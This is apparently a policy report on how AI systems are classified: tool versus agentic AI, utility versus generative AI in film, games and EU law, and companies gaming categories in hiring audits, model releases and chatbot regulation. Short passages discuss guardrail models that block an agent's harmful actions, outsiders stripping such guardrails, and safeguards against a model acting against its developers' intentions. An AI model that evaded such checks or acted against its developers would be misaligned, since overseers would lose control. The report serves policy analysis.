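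Bengio and colleagues would probably object to the model itself, even before the company added any software. Most commercial models have had the instruction training and reinforcement learning that Scientist AI avoids, so they may have goals even when they only answer questions. With a properly trained Predictor, the added software would be the only intended source of agency, and an auditor could read its code. This would make the conversion to an agent visible but would not prevent it, and the 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agentic system.

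### Economic pressure towards autonomy

Genewein and colleagues argue that sustained rivalry between groups favours technologies that make them more competitive, whatever the effect on human welfare. Programs like the drug company's could spread for that reason. Its laboratory can run experiments while the chemists sleep, so a rival that waits for its own chemists each morning will run fewer.

Drexler answers by distinguishing quick decisions from important ones. In missile guidance or financial trading, waiting for a person may mean losing, so he expected people to hand those decisions to AI. Strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, so he expected senior people to keep making those choices. This argument is persuasive for a drug company's choice of which disease to work on, but much less so for the hundreds of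 small choices that determine what the company learns about the disease.

The market has moved further towards autonomy since March 2025, when Aguirre's essay described close human involvement as characteristic of most AI systems. Companies were already selling subscribers agents that browse the web and fill in forms that year, and OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse followed in 2026. Companies now commonly promote autonomy as a selling point, though Dots still ask permission for some actions.

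Bengio and colleagues plan for the possibility that companies will build agents anyway. Scientist AI could check an agent's proposed actions and block any that seem likely to cause harm under a plausible reading of its safety rules. They say the guardrail must match or exceed the capability of the agent it checks. Scientist AI would therefore have to be at least as capable as the leading companies' agents, but without some of the training methods those companies use. For the short term, they suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails, which is practical but relies on models whose honesty they doubt.

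### Conversion by outsiders

Designing an AI system as a tool offers little protection against someone who has a copy of the model. They can write the loop that turns answers into actions and leave out the guardrail. Those who propose tool AI largely agree. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures need support from laws and treaties. Aguirre would strongly restrict what developers may release publicly, because users can remove the safeguards from open models. Drexler warns that advanced services would make it easier to build dangerous agents, though he also hopes to use them for defence.

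Conversion is easier to detect if the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Software that sends thousands of questions overnight, each containing the result of the previous experiment, leaves a recognisable pattern. The developer could slow the account down, ask the customer what the software does, or require a guardrail. A careful customer could disguise the pattern, but would lose some of the speed that made the loop attractive.

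For these proposals, the choice between open and hosted models therefore matters more than the model's design. Even if a Scientist AI with public weights developed no goals during training, someone could build it into an agent within a day of its release.

### What people would give up

Critics can say that tools would leave much of AI's value unused. Genewein and colleagues mention AI converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafting patches for them. Such work involves many rounds of making a change, testing it and responding to the result.

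Aguirre replies that powerful tools in the hands of existing experts would provide almost everything people want. He thinks physicists don't need an AI physicist because there are already human ones. He admits that some medical advances would take longer and that this is a real drawback. But he argues for waiting, because people could still build AGI later and may be unable to correct a disastrous mistake.

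Bengio and colleagues try to reduce the disadvantage of forgoing autonomous AI by showing how a non-agentic AI could plan research. It would suggest experiments that are likely to reveal which of several theories is right. For example, a toxicity test is worth running if half of the leading theories predict that a compound will be toxic, but testing whether the compound dissolves would reveal very little if they all predict that it will. People could then choose from the suggestions and run the experiments themselves.

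Gwern's point about checking time applies here. An hour of human review adds little to a two-year trial, but it takes far longer than a two-second software test. Tools can therefore replace agents with little delay in much of medicine and physical science, but with a large delay in software. Adding an automatic loop would recover the lost speed, but it would also restore the agency that the proposals were meant to limit.

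### Whether caps and liability could hold the line

Aguirre's caps are meant to work even when a system's design can't prevent misuse. A cap on training computation limits how capable the model can be, whatever software someone later connects to it. But developers learn to achieve more with the same computation. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and perhaps sixfold. After three years under a fixed cap, a developer could build a model that would originally have needed 27 times the permitted computation at the lower rate, or 216 times at the higher. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady.

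The drug company's conversion would also use no training computation. A cap on operating computation is more relevant, because it could limit how many suggestions the laboratory's model produces each night. It would work best against very large or very fast systems, but a slow agent that placed one dangerous order a week could stay well below the cap.

Strict liability applies more directly to the step that turned the model into an agent. If a company were liable for the full cost of any accident in an automated laboratory, but had a safe harbour when a chemist stayed in charge, keeping the chemist might become cheaper despite being slower. Liability would have to cover the company that added the autonomy as well as the model's developer, and the defendant would have to be able to pay. A large drug company could probably pay for a chemical spill, but no company could compensate people for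 a catastrophe that killed millions, and an anonymous user of an open model might never be brought to court.

Caps mainly slow the growth of capability at the few companies that can afford huge training runs, and liability mainly influences how established businesses use a model. Neither would do much about a capable model that is already public.

### Exempting narrow AI from an international agreement

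Aguirre wants countries to agree on longer-term limits, as they have for nuclear weapons. An agreement that banned AGI but allowed tools would need an exemption that a rival country's inspectors could apply. An exemption for systems "intended for" a single purpose would not work, because a government could describe any general model as a medical assistant.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a stricter basis for classification in their discussion of narrow agents. Developers can limit a narrow agent's knowledge and actions to one field, such as driving a car or operating drug-discovery equipment. An inspector could examine the training data, the kinds of input the system accepts and the machinery it controls. AlphaGo would easily qualify as narrow, but a general model would not, even if a drug company used it only for chemistry.

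The exemption should remove a system only from the ban on AGI. A protein-design model such as ESM3 could qualify as narrow and still be dangerous. Aguirre acknowledges this when he compares tool AI to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but doesn't compete with its owner. Countries would need separate controls on dangerous narrow systems.

These proposals would also need most of the countries with advanced AI to take part. Genewein and colleagues call aligned international rules an elusive and perhaps unrealistic goal, and warn that development could move to places with weaker oversight. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because so few companies make AI chips. Governments can use that to find the largest training projects, but inspectors would still have to examine the finished systems to determine which were narrow.

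## Utility AI and generative AI in the creative industries

Unions, film studios and game shops distinguish AI that helps people do creative work from AI that makes the work itself. The first kind has several names, including utility, assistive and traditional AI, while most people call the second generative AI. The label can determine how much a screenwriter earns or whether a game's shop page carries a notice about AI. But one image model can both remove grain from an old photograph and create a new picture, so its label depends on the task and on whose rules apply.

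### How the unions define generative AI

In 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, agreed with the studios to define generative AI as AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material" (*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI*, 2023). The examples include ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as the technology used in computer-generated imagery and visual effects, and software programmed for "operational and analytical functions".

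According to WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence*, a company that gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay must now treat her as the screenplay's first writer. The company must also tell her if any material it gives her came from AI. It can't require her to use ChatGPT, though she may choose to if the company consents. Writers wanted the first-writer rule because revising a script pays much less than creating one. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) describes their concern that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire writers only to revise them.

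A studio would gain little by calling its script generator "traditional AI", because the two sides agreed that neither traditional nor generative AI is a writer, and a program that writes scripts produces written material.

The WGA and the studios left the definition unchanged in their next agreement, which runs until May 2030 (WGA, 2026). They added a clause requiring any company that licenses scripts to an outside firm, for payment, to train a "public-facing commercially available" generative system to notify the Guild and discuss the licence if asked. The clause would not require notice from a studio that trained a private system on its own scripts.

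Other entertainment contracts use similar wording. One clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Clause in Contracts* lists the voice companies ElevenLabs and Respeecher as generative AI. It exempts technologies "programmed to perform specific functions", such as those already used in production. A video game clause, also collected by Law Insider, gives character animation as an example of traditional AI.

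These definitions combine a description of the technology with a list of jobs, and the two can conflict. A modern noise-removal tool learns patterns from data and produces an image, as generative AI does. The writers' agreement names Midjourney as generative, but an effects artist who uses it to paint a city skyline is doing a job that the agreement associates with traditional AI. The exemption for technologies "already used" adds the date as a criterion, which favours familiar tools whatever they do.

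### Four meanings of "generative"

Much of the confusion arises because "generative" can refer to how a model works, what it produces, whose work it was trained on, or how little a person contributed.

The technical meaning of "generative" is the oldest. In statistics, a discriminative model learns to tell categories apart. Given a picture, it estimates the probability of each label, P(label | picture). A generative model learns how probable different pictures are, P(picture), and can produce new ones. Ronge, Maier and Rathgeber (2025) argue that discussions should keep this technical sense apart from the public one. One of their test cases is BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words but was used by developers mostly to analyse text.

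In public debate, "generative" usually refers to the output, such as a new picture or song. Many artists also use the word for systems that developers trained on artists' work without permission. Others use it to refer to how little effort the work takes, and object when someone types a sentence and presents the result as their own creation.

A product can be generative in one of these senses and not in another. Chambers (2025), in *Rethinking how we think about AI in the Creative Community*, separates generative AI, which makes creative assets, from assistive AI, which performs a specific, predefined task, often at the press of a button. Chambers, who works at Adobe but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that generative models or large language models power most of the examples. The technical sense therefore doesn't separate the two groups.

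Training data doesn't separate utility AI from generative AI either. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Considering Generative AI in Art and Content Creation*, by three researchers at Dolby Laboratories, points out that artists can commission models trained on their own work. A painter who did so would have a fully generative system that used nobody else's work without consent. A company could also train a noise remover on millions of photographs without permission and still sell it as a utility.

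### Rules for games, streaming and awards

Valve, which runs the PC game shop Steam, has required developers since 2024 to disclose their use of generative AI, and it displays their answers on each game's page. It revised the form in January 2026. The new text, quoted in Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use*, requires developers to disclose AI used to create content that "ships with your game and is consumed by players". "Efficiency gains" from AI-powered development tools are not its focus. According to 80 Level's *Steam Has Clarified Its Rules on the Use of AI*, the requirement covers artwork, audio, narrative, marketing material and translation for other markets.

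The form also separates content that developers made in advance from content that an AI system generates during play. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers of games with live generation must describe the guardrails that keep the AI system from producing illegal material. That requirement makes sense because developers can't inspect live-generated content before release, as they can a finished picture.

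Netflix's rules also depend on where the output is used. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists five conditions for using generative tools, including that the material is temporary and stays out of the final product. A production that can't confirm all five has to ask for guidance. Cartoon Brew reports that putting AI-generated material in the finished programme requires written approval, even for a prop or a piece of background art. An art department that meets the other conditions can therefore generate ideas for a spaceship without asking, but it needs permission to put a generated poster on the set wall.

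Eligibility and judging for the Oscars depend more on the human contribution. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* introduced the principle that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances. Voters were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) set firmer requirements. People must write the screenplays, and eligible roles must be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". The Academy may ask film-makers for more information about their use of AI.

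None of these schemes bans generative AI outright. Apart from the Academy's, they give little weight to how much a person contributed. A game artist who spends a month correcting a generated painting has the same duty to disclose on Steam as one who uploads it untouched.

### The EU's exemption for assistive editing

European lawmakers wrote a version of the distinction into Article 50(2) of the AI Act. Providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin, for example with an invisible watermark. The requirement doesn't apply to the extent that the system performs an assistive function for standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

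The European Commission (2026) explained both exemptions in guidelines published on 20 July. Standard editing means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Whether an alteration is substantial depends on much the same factors, assessed case by case.

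The exemption applies to each output, not to the whole product. If a photo editor can both remove dust spots and replace faces, its provider has to mark only the replaced faces. This suits general models much better than labelling the product would, because adding a new function doesn't change the status of the old ones. But it is harder for the provider, because an object-removal tool might delete a crisp packet from a photo of a beach or a minister from a photo of a meeting, and the software would have to detect which deletion changes the meaning. A cautious provider would probably mark everything the tool produces.

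The Commission itself had trouble deciding where standard editing ends. The European Commission (2026) had classified several common edits differently in a draft that it put out for consultation in May:

| Edit | Draft, May 2026 | Final guidelines, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating text with AI | Mark | Exempt |
| Colouring a black-and-white photograph | Mark | Exempt |
| Blurring faces | Mark | Exempt |
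| Deleting a visible background | Mark | Exempt |
| Summarising text | Mark | Mark |

The test's wording was almost identical in both versions, and the technology can't have changed much in ten weeks. Colouring is the most questionable of the new exemptions, because the model has to supply colours that the film never recorded. That may not matter for a dress in a family portrait, but viewers could use the colour of a soldier's uniform to identify his army.

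A related attempt to separate the two classes failed. Independent experts drafting a voluntary code for the Commission wanted users of AI to sort deepfakes and certain published texts into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". In *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the Commission announced that this classification had been "completely removed". Freshfields reports that the final code still offers one icon for fully generated content and another for content that AI has modified. Companies can use these icons to show the difference, but the code no longer requires them to classify everything.

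The guidelines are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission wants them to guide how national authorities enforce the law. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) says that systems already on sale by then had until 2 December to comply, so there has been little time for disputes over the exemption.

### Four hard cases

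Four ordinary jobs illustrate how much the rules differ. The entries for union contracts reflect the most likely readings of the contracts' definitions, which are open to interpretation.

| | Union contracts | Steam | Oscars | Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise or enlarging a picture | Traditional, if the tool has one specific function | Unclear if the result appears in the game | Voters weigh human authorship | Exempt unless the meaning changes |
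| Filling part of an image | Generative, unless it counts as visual effects | Disclose if players see it | Voters weigh human authorship | Exempt when extending a frame; mark an added object that changes the meaning |
| Drafting a game's code | Depends on the contract | No disclosure | Not relevant | Outside the rule |
| Dubbing with an AI voice | Generative | Disclose | A human must have performed an eligible role | Mark if it imitates a particular person |

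The technical meaning of "generative" can't separate utility AI from generative AI, because both can work by removing noise. Many image generators are diffusion models, which developers train by adding random noise to pictures and teaching the network to remove it. To create a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The same operation can therefore clean a grainy photograph or create a new landscape, depending on whether it starts from the photograph or from pure noise.

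Enlarging a picture also means inventing pixels. If a program makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high, only one pixel in sixteen can come from the original, and the program has to calculate the rest. Simple software blends neighbouring pixels, but a generative model adds plausible texture. The Dolby researchers warn that image tools can insert or omit details, and that programs that separate the instruments in a recording can lose the fading sound of a cymbal.

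The union contracts would usually treat a noise remover as traditional because of its function, while the Commission looks at how the picture has changed. The Commission's approach works better when the invented detail matters. Sharper leaves on a tree don't change a picture's meaning, but an invented number plate could mislead viewers of a documentary. But the editor may not notice that the program has added invented detail.

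How a tool that fills in part of an image is classified depends mostly on whether the output is new content. The Commission exempts "pixel filling" used to fit a picture to a different screen shape, but requires a mark when someone inserts an object that changes the meaning. Chambers would also consider the person's role, because filling a gap in one's own photograph can extend a creator's work, whereas generating a finished logo replaces it. Neither Steam nor Article 50(2) makes this distinction, although it matters to a designer's livelihood.

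Code is new content by any ordinary standard, and one film and television contract collected by Law Insider lists it alongside text, video and images. Valve doesn't require developers to disclose generated code because players don't consume it directly. The Commission excludes code from its marking rule, which is meant to keep people from being deceived, because programmers write it for computers to run. On Steam, a game programmed entirely by hand therefore needs a notice if it contains a single generated poster, while a game with nearly all its code generated needs none if people made everything the players see and hear.

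Dubbing combines tasks that the Commission treats differently. The Commission exempts AI translation of text, so a studio can translate the script without marking it. If software then speaks the lines in the original actor's voice, the provider has to mark the recording, because the Commission requires a mark for realistic speech in a specific person's voice. Netflix requires written approval for replicating or altering an actor's voice. The Commission does exempt a customised artificial voice that lets a disabled person communicate, because it conveys what that person means to say. The same model could produce both voices, so here the human contribution determines whether a mark is required.

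Film awards have not settled the question. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) discusses the AI-altered voices in *The Brutalist* and *Emilia Pérez*. In *The Brutalist*, the film-makers used software to improve the actors' Hungarian pronunciation, but the actors performed the scenes themselves. An AI-generated performance by the late Val Kilmer is harder to fit within the Academy's wording. Euronews' *Oscars new rules announced* (2026) reports that the Academy declined to comment on whether that performance is eligible and promised to review such cases one by one.

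### Whether the exemption protects useful tools or hides AI

People who favour an exemption for utility AI argue that a notice covering every use of AI would soon be useless. Binns and Thomas say most mainstream films already use AI, and Valve explains its revision similarly, saying that many development programs now have AI built in. If one automatic code suggestion triggered a notice, nearly every new game would carry one, and players could no longer use the notices to pick out games with generated art.

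Some artists reject that reasoning. The Dolby researchers call these artists' position "contamination theory", the view that any use of AI taints a work, whether it reduced wind noise or produced a whole film from a prompt. The researchers think a pragmatist would place uses on a gradient. Contamination theory is hard to defend as an account of authorship, since removing wind noise doesn't change the performance. It is easier to defend as an objection to training, since someone who believes that a company took artists' work without permission has the same complaint about any tool the company built with it.

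The exemption can also hide uses that people care about. Suppose a game studio dismisses its concept artists, generates hundreds of designs and pays a few remaining artists to redraw the best ones by hand. Players see only the hand-drawn versions, so the studio could argue that Valve's form doesn't require disclosure. That doesn't harm players who only want to avoid deceptive images, but those who want to support studios that employ artists have no way to find out what the studio did.

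The remake of *Tomb Raider* shows that studios have little reason to disclose more AI use than they must. Its Steam page carried an AI disclosure, although its developer, Crystal Dynamics, described the final content as "human-crafted". *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI* describes an angry public reaction and argues that, if Crystal Dynamics's description was accurate, Valve's revised rules had not required the disclosure. Other studios would conclude that it is safer to disclose only what the form requires. One case can't show how often developers disclose too much or too little, and AI uses that never reach the player are the hardest for outsiders to discover.

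Both sides have a good case because they want the label for different purposes. Valve's distinction works reasonably well for telling players what they are looking at. The writers' agreement works for pay because it applies when a company hands a writer a script. Neither identifies whose work a model was trained on. WGA West has supported separate bills on training data, but these rely on the generative label too. California's Assembly Bill 412, for example, would require developers to tell copyright owners how they used the owners' material to train generative models. Whether it covered a noise remover would again depend on what counts as generative. Requiring disclosure for every model trained on copyrighted work would avoid that dispute.

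A more specific notice would also help. A player would learn far more from "People drew the art; AI translated the dialogue and wrote some of the code" than from either "generative" or "assistive", and a developer could write it in a minute. It would still be difficult to check, because Steam's form depends on developers' own answers and the Academy has to ask film-makers what they did. Outsiders can test for the EU's watermarks without relying on the company. A mark is good evidence that AI made or altered a picture, but a missing mark doesn't rule that out, since AI could have coloured the picture and removed its background with the provider's full compliance.

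## Cases in which category boundaries were gamed or disputed

Steam relies on game developers to report their own use of generative AI. Similarly, a New York City law on hiring software leaves each employer to judge whether its software is covered, and most of the employers that researchers checked had published nothing. AI companies have also released models without the expected safety documents by calling them experimental or "not frontier". Regulators have struggled to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is.

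It is hard to prove that a company meant to avoid a duty, because a company that honestly reads a vague rule in its own favour may behave the same way. The evidence of intent is stronger when a company changes its plans in response to a changed definition, or describes the same product differently to customers and to regulators.

### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed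 the definition in its own rules. The law applies only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement

Suppose an employer gives a CV-scoring program 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions and splits the rest equally between an interview and a written test. The program needs an audit. If the employer cuts the program's share to 33% and raises the interview's to 34%, the program no longer needs one, as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule people. The software and most of the hiring decisions would stay the same.

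The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it recommends 50% of the men and 36% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 36/50, or 0.72. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched employers' websites for audits and notices to candidates in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

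The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit. Some may have had no such software, while others may have sent notices by e-mail or still been looking for an auditor. Many may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others had to. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not cover them.

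People who advise employers provide some of the best evidence about motives. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black interviewed Paul White, an auditor. Several of White's clients set their audits aside after the city published its final definition in April 2023, telling him that people were involved enough in their decisions. Some of them may have been right, since the definition had become narrower. But a lawyer quoted in the same article said that recruiters often don't read all the lowest-ranked applications. If software cuts hundreds of applicants to 30 before anyone looks, no human has made a decision about the rejected applicants, however carefully a recruiter considers the 30.

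Other employers considered not using the software for jobs in New York, and one told Wright and colleagues that it had done so. Not using the software avoids the audit but respects the law, because candidates in the city no longer face an unaudited tool.

Evidence of avoidance is clearer among employers that accepted that the law covered them. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors in that study had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Employers had a financial reason to publish selectively. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500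 a year, but a published audit with bad results could help someone win much more in a discrimination case.

The city did little to check. Commissioner Mayuga told the city council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 suggests one reason there were so few. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

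The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. But all 32 had published audits, so neither review could find an employer that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to it.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. The department promised better handling of complaints and closer review of audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. These reforms should improve published audits, but they will do much less about employers that publish none, since a rejected applicant rarely knows how much weight a score had and so has little basis for a complaint.

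State legislators have proposed a broader remedy. The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly treat themselves as outside the city's law if human managers play the predominant role. It says the state bills would close this loophole. The bills would also let applicants sue employers and the companies that make or sell the tools. A lawsuit could force an employer to reveal how it used a score, which a job seeker can't learn from a website.

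### Experimental models and models that are "not frontier"

In 2023 OpenAI, Google and other AI companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. The promise covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. It was unclear whether "current" referred to the frontier in 2023 or at the time of each release.

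Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally reports a model's tests and limitations. Google said the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But it was also advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, and within days people could use it for free, so the public faced the same risks as with a finished product. This is fairly good evidence that the "experimental" label was convenient, though Google said it had tested the model before release, and companies do use early releases to find faults.

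After criticism from researchers and journalists, Google published a short model card in April, before the model was generally available. Dozens of British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it had kept them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, its equivalent document. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model". That was defensible as a ranking, since OpenAI's own o3 was better at reasoning, but it was a poor guide to safety. GPT-4.1 had done worse than the older GPT-4o in Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, a result that a developer choosing between the two would have wanted to know about.

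OpenAI put GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT in May and published some safety results for it on a new web page. In both cases, publicity led to the release of documents within weeks, but people were already using the models by then.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it harder for a developer to avoid reporting by calling a model "experimental". A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the law defines frontier models by training computation, not by their place in the rankings. An "experimental" frontier model sold to the public therefore counts as deployed. But the law excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still try to describe a wide preview as an evaluation.

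SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The first prominent dispute under the law concerned a company's description of its model's abilities. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity ability as "high", and the group argued that this required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said that it had complied with the law.

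OpenAI wrote the framework itself and interpreted it after building the model. This shows a weakness in the law, though it doesn't show bad faith. A state can enforce a company's promise only as far as the promise is clear, so the company has a reason to leave its most demanding commitments vague.

### OpenAI's argument about GPT-3

OpenAI had similarly distinguished a model's abilities from its risks four years earlier, when European lawmakers were drafting the AI Act. Some proposals would have classed general-purpose systems as high-risk because customers could put them to high-risk uses. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, which *Time* magazine published the next year. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", OpenAI wrote, but it conceded that people could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways.

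The statement was correct under the Commission's original proposal, because GPT-3 had no intended purpose. But OpenAI sold access to it, so under that argument the main duties would have fallen on OpenAI's customers.

This was lobbying, an open attempt to influence a rule before it exists, and it shows only that OpenAI wanted lighter duties. Critics found the paper awkward because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was publicly calling for AI regulation when it appeared. Other technology companies made much the same case to EU officials, so nobody can say how much difference OpenAI's paper made.

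Lawmakers did not make general-purpose models high-risk as a class, but the Act's separate chapter on them gives developers duties regardless of a model's purpose, which answers much of OpenAI's argument. The Commission's draft rule on broadly marketed assistants does the same for finished systems.

### Companion chatbots in California

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which people may treat as friends or partners. It defines them partly by capability, as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be children to take a break.

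The law excludes several kinds of product:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance
- characters in video games that can discuss only the game and can't talk about subjects such as mental health or self-harm
- voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or produce answers likely to provoke an emotional response

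A general assistant such as ChatGPT fits none of these well. Its maker may sell it for productivity, but people also use it to discuss personal matters such as divorce, and the word "only" excludes a product with both uses. A company could still argue that an assistant doesn't meet "social needs", which the law doesn't define. That argument would be difficult to make about an assistant that remembers earlier conversations and answers warmly.

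New York's law on AI companions has a broader exclusion than California's. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so a company's advertising can help exempt a general assistant even if thousands of people use it for companionship. California's law gives less weight to advertising than to what the product can do and how people use it.

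The California wording can also cover too much. Under a literal reading, a coding assistant loses its exclusion when a programmer starts confiding in it. The exclusions for games and smart speakers will probably become harder to use as companies put general models into both. A game character with a fixed script can't discuss self-harm, but a studio that builds a character on a general model has to keep it on the subject of the game. Lei and colleagues found that many models failed to stay on topic when users disguised off-topic questions.

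This disagreement is about how to read the law, and a company's unfavourable reading of the law's exclusions is not in itself evidence of evasion. The duties are also fairly light, so a company with a general assistant may find it cheaper to add break reminders and a suicide-prevention procedure than to argue in court that its product isn't a companion, particularly since SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue.

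### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT posed a classification problem for the European Commission because it resembled more than one kind of service under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. The law puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, such as social networks, and very large online search engines. Both categories require at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

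EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. ChatGPT can search the web, but it can also answer from what the model learned in training. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission called it a "hybrid service" and designated it a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated.

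The user figures made it hard to dispute that ChatGPT's search function was large enough to be designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives 159.1 million users for the search function alone, an average over the six months to 31 March (Creatives Unite, *Commission*, 2026). Even if two-thirds of those people had not really been searching, the remaining 53 million would have met the DSA's size threshold.

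Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024. The company therefore doesn't appear to have claimed a more convenient class. The dispute is mainly about whether the search engine class fits a product that most people use for conversation.

It isn't obvious which class would have been more lenient. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platforms have duties to moderate content but also receive a legal protection known as safe harbour, under which they are generally not liable for what their users upload. Applying that protection to ChatGPT would imply that its answers are somebody else's content, although OpenAI's own system writes them.

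Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act may leave most of its conversations uncovered. In Stan's example, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the law, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though misinformation could do more harm there. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik saw the Act as a possible check on health misinformation, but if ChatGPT answers a question about chest pain without searching the web, the classification may not cover that answer.

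Joan Barata, a law professor quoted by Tech Policy Press before the decision, thought ChatGPT fitted none of the law's three basic categories, which cover companies that transmit, temporarily store or host information. His objection is stronger for ordinary chat than for the store where people publish custom GPTs, because OpenAI hosts other people's work in the store.

MLex reported that a group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and chat functions were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. The Commission's decision doesn't answer these questions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which covered the app's social network but not its private messages. They suggest that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of its search engine,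 since the same model selects the sources and writes the answer.

OpenAI has to comply from January 2027, although Creatives Unite gave the deadline as the end of November. It will have to assess and reduce risks such as harm to elections and minors, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a record of the advertisements it shows. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue. Nobody can tell whether the designation has made ChatGPT's answers safer until researchers have used their access to the data.

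### Which moves depend on general capability

Companies could use most of these moves with narrow software too. General capability makes some of them much cheaper, though, and gives companies more classes to choose from:

| Move | Main example | Does it depend on general capability? | Response so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording the purpose | OpenAI's case for GPT-3 | Partly: a general product can drop a sensitive use from its description and still do it | Separate duties for models; a draft rule on broad marketing |
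| Adding a nominal human decision | Hiring in New York | No | Better complaint handling, but no systematic search for uncovered employers |
| Choosing the release label | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 | Mostly no | Late documents after publicity, then a legal duty at deployment |
| Falling between two classes | ChatGPT in the EU | Yes | Designation based on the number of search users |

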